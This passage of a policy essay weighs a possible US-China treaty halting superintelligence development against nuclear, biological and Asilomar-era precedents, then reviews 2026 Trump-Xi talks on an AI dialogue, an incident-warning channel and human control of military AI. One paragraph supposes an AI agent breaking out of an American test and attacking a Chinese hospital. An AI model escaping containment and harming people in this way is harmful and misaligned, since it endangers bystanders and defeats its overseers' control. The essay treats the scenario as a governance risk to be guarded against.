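In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work, and that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

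A joint halt to AI development would be easier to agree on than disarmament in one respect, because neither the United States nor China would have to destroy a superintelligence it already owned. But the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would have to stop before catching up.

The nuclear test bans were more modest. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, but experts disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways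 to measure explosions. Inspectors of an AI treaty would face similar arguments over how many computing operations a training run had used.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered countries without nuclear weapons access to civil nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. The MIRI draft copies this bargain by letting members keep AI chips under supervision. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive even one superintelligence built in secret.

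The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred its enemies. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992. The Soviet programme is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research, because weapons laboratories can look like medical ones and even a programme with that many employees did not produce a timely whistleblower.

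Scientists had more success when they acted early and gave up little. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments began when biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone them. At the Asilomar conference in California the next year, scientists agreed which experiments to resume and which to keep avoiding, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms. The field was small, relied heavily on public grants, and had hardly any commercial products. But the scientists' restraint did not extend to Soviet weapons scientists, who used the same techniques in secret.

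In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror life, bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating them and stopped. Their call is the closest precedent for a ban on superintelligence because it concerns something nobody has built and would still allow research on mirror-image molecules for medicine. But mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away, and no company's income depends on them.

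AI is more like nuclear technology than like either of the biologists' cases, because it is lucrative and governments think it could decide a war. The nuclear agreements that held allowed the major powers to keep their arsenals. A 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow required each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, but both countries kept enough weapons to deter an attack. A state that gave up superintelligence would have no such reserve if its rival cheated, so it would need either better verification than the nuclear treaties provided or a way to stop the cheating in time.

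### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to halt AI development. On 24 September 2026, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but did not say that this required anyone to slow down.

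CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Trump treats the lead as a reason to continue, although in Roussel's model a clear lead makes it easier for the stronger state to stop. China has little reason to accept Amodei's plan, under which it would lose access to chips while American companies used their lead to slow down.

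The United States and China decided to start an official dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they formally established it "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both the Chinese and American texts, and neither contains a commitment to slow AI development.

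The warning channel could still be useful. If an AI agent broke out of an American test and attacked a Chinese hospital, the attack might look deliberate unless someone in Washington could quickly explain it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other.

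In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should also let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Doing so would be a small step of the kind that Scher and colleagues place at the start of their staged plan. Shared tests would help governments recognise a dangerous model but would not oblige anyone to stop training it.

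Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. This goes further than Xi's 2024 promise with President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or what counts as a major operation. Even a written promise would be difficult to verify, because an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would still technically be involved in the decision.

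Trump has become slightly more open to rules, but not to a halt. After the Shenzhen summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" to mean AI, as he prefers. Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead, and called its frontier laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

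An American government might try to use these chip controls to manage the danger without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very strong security preserve the American lead. That lead could give American companies time to be careful, but the policy doesn't require them to use it that way. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to monitor than today's few suppliers.

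Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks current relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the limited results of the September summit. He argues that any cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A serious AI accident could change both governments' views, as could better evidence that they would lose control of a superintelligence. In the meantime, engineers could develop the sensors, secure chips and inspection methods that a treaty would need, so that governments that suddenly wanted a halt would not have to wait years for them.
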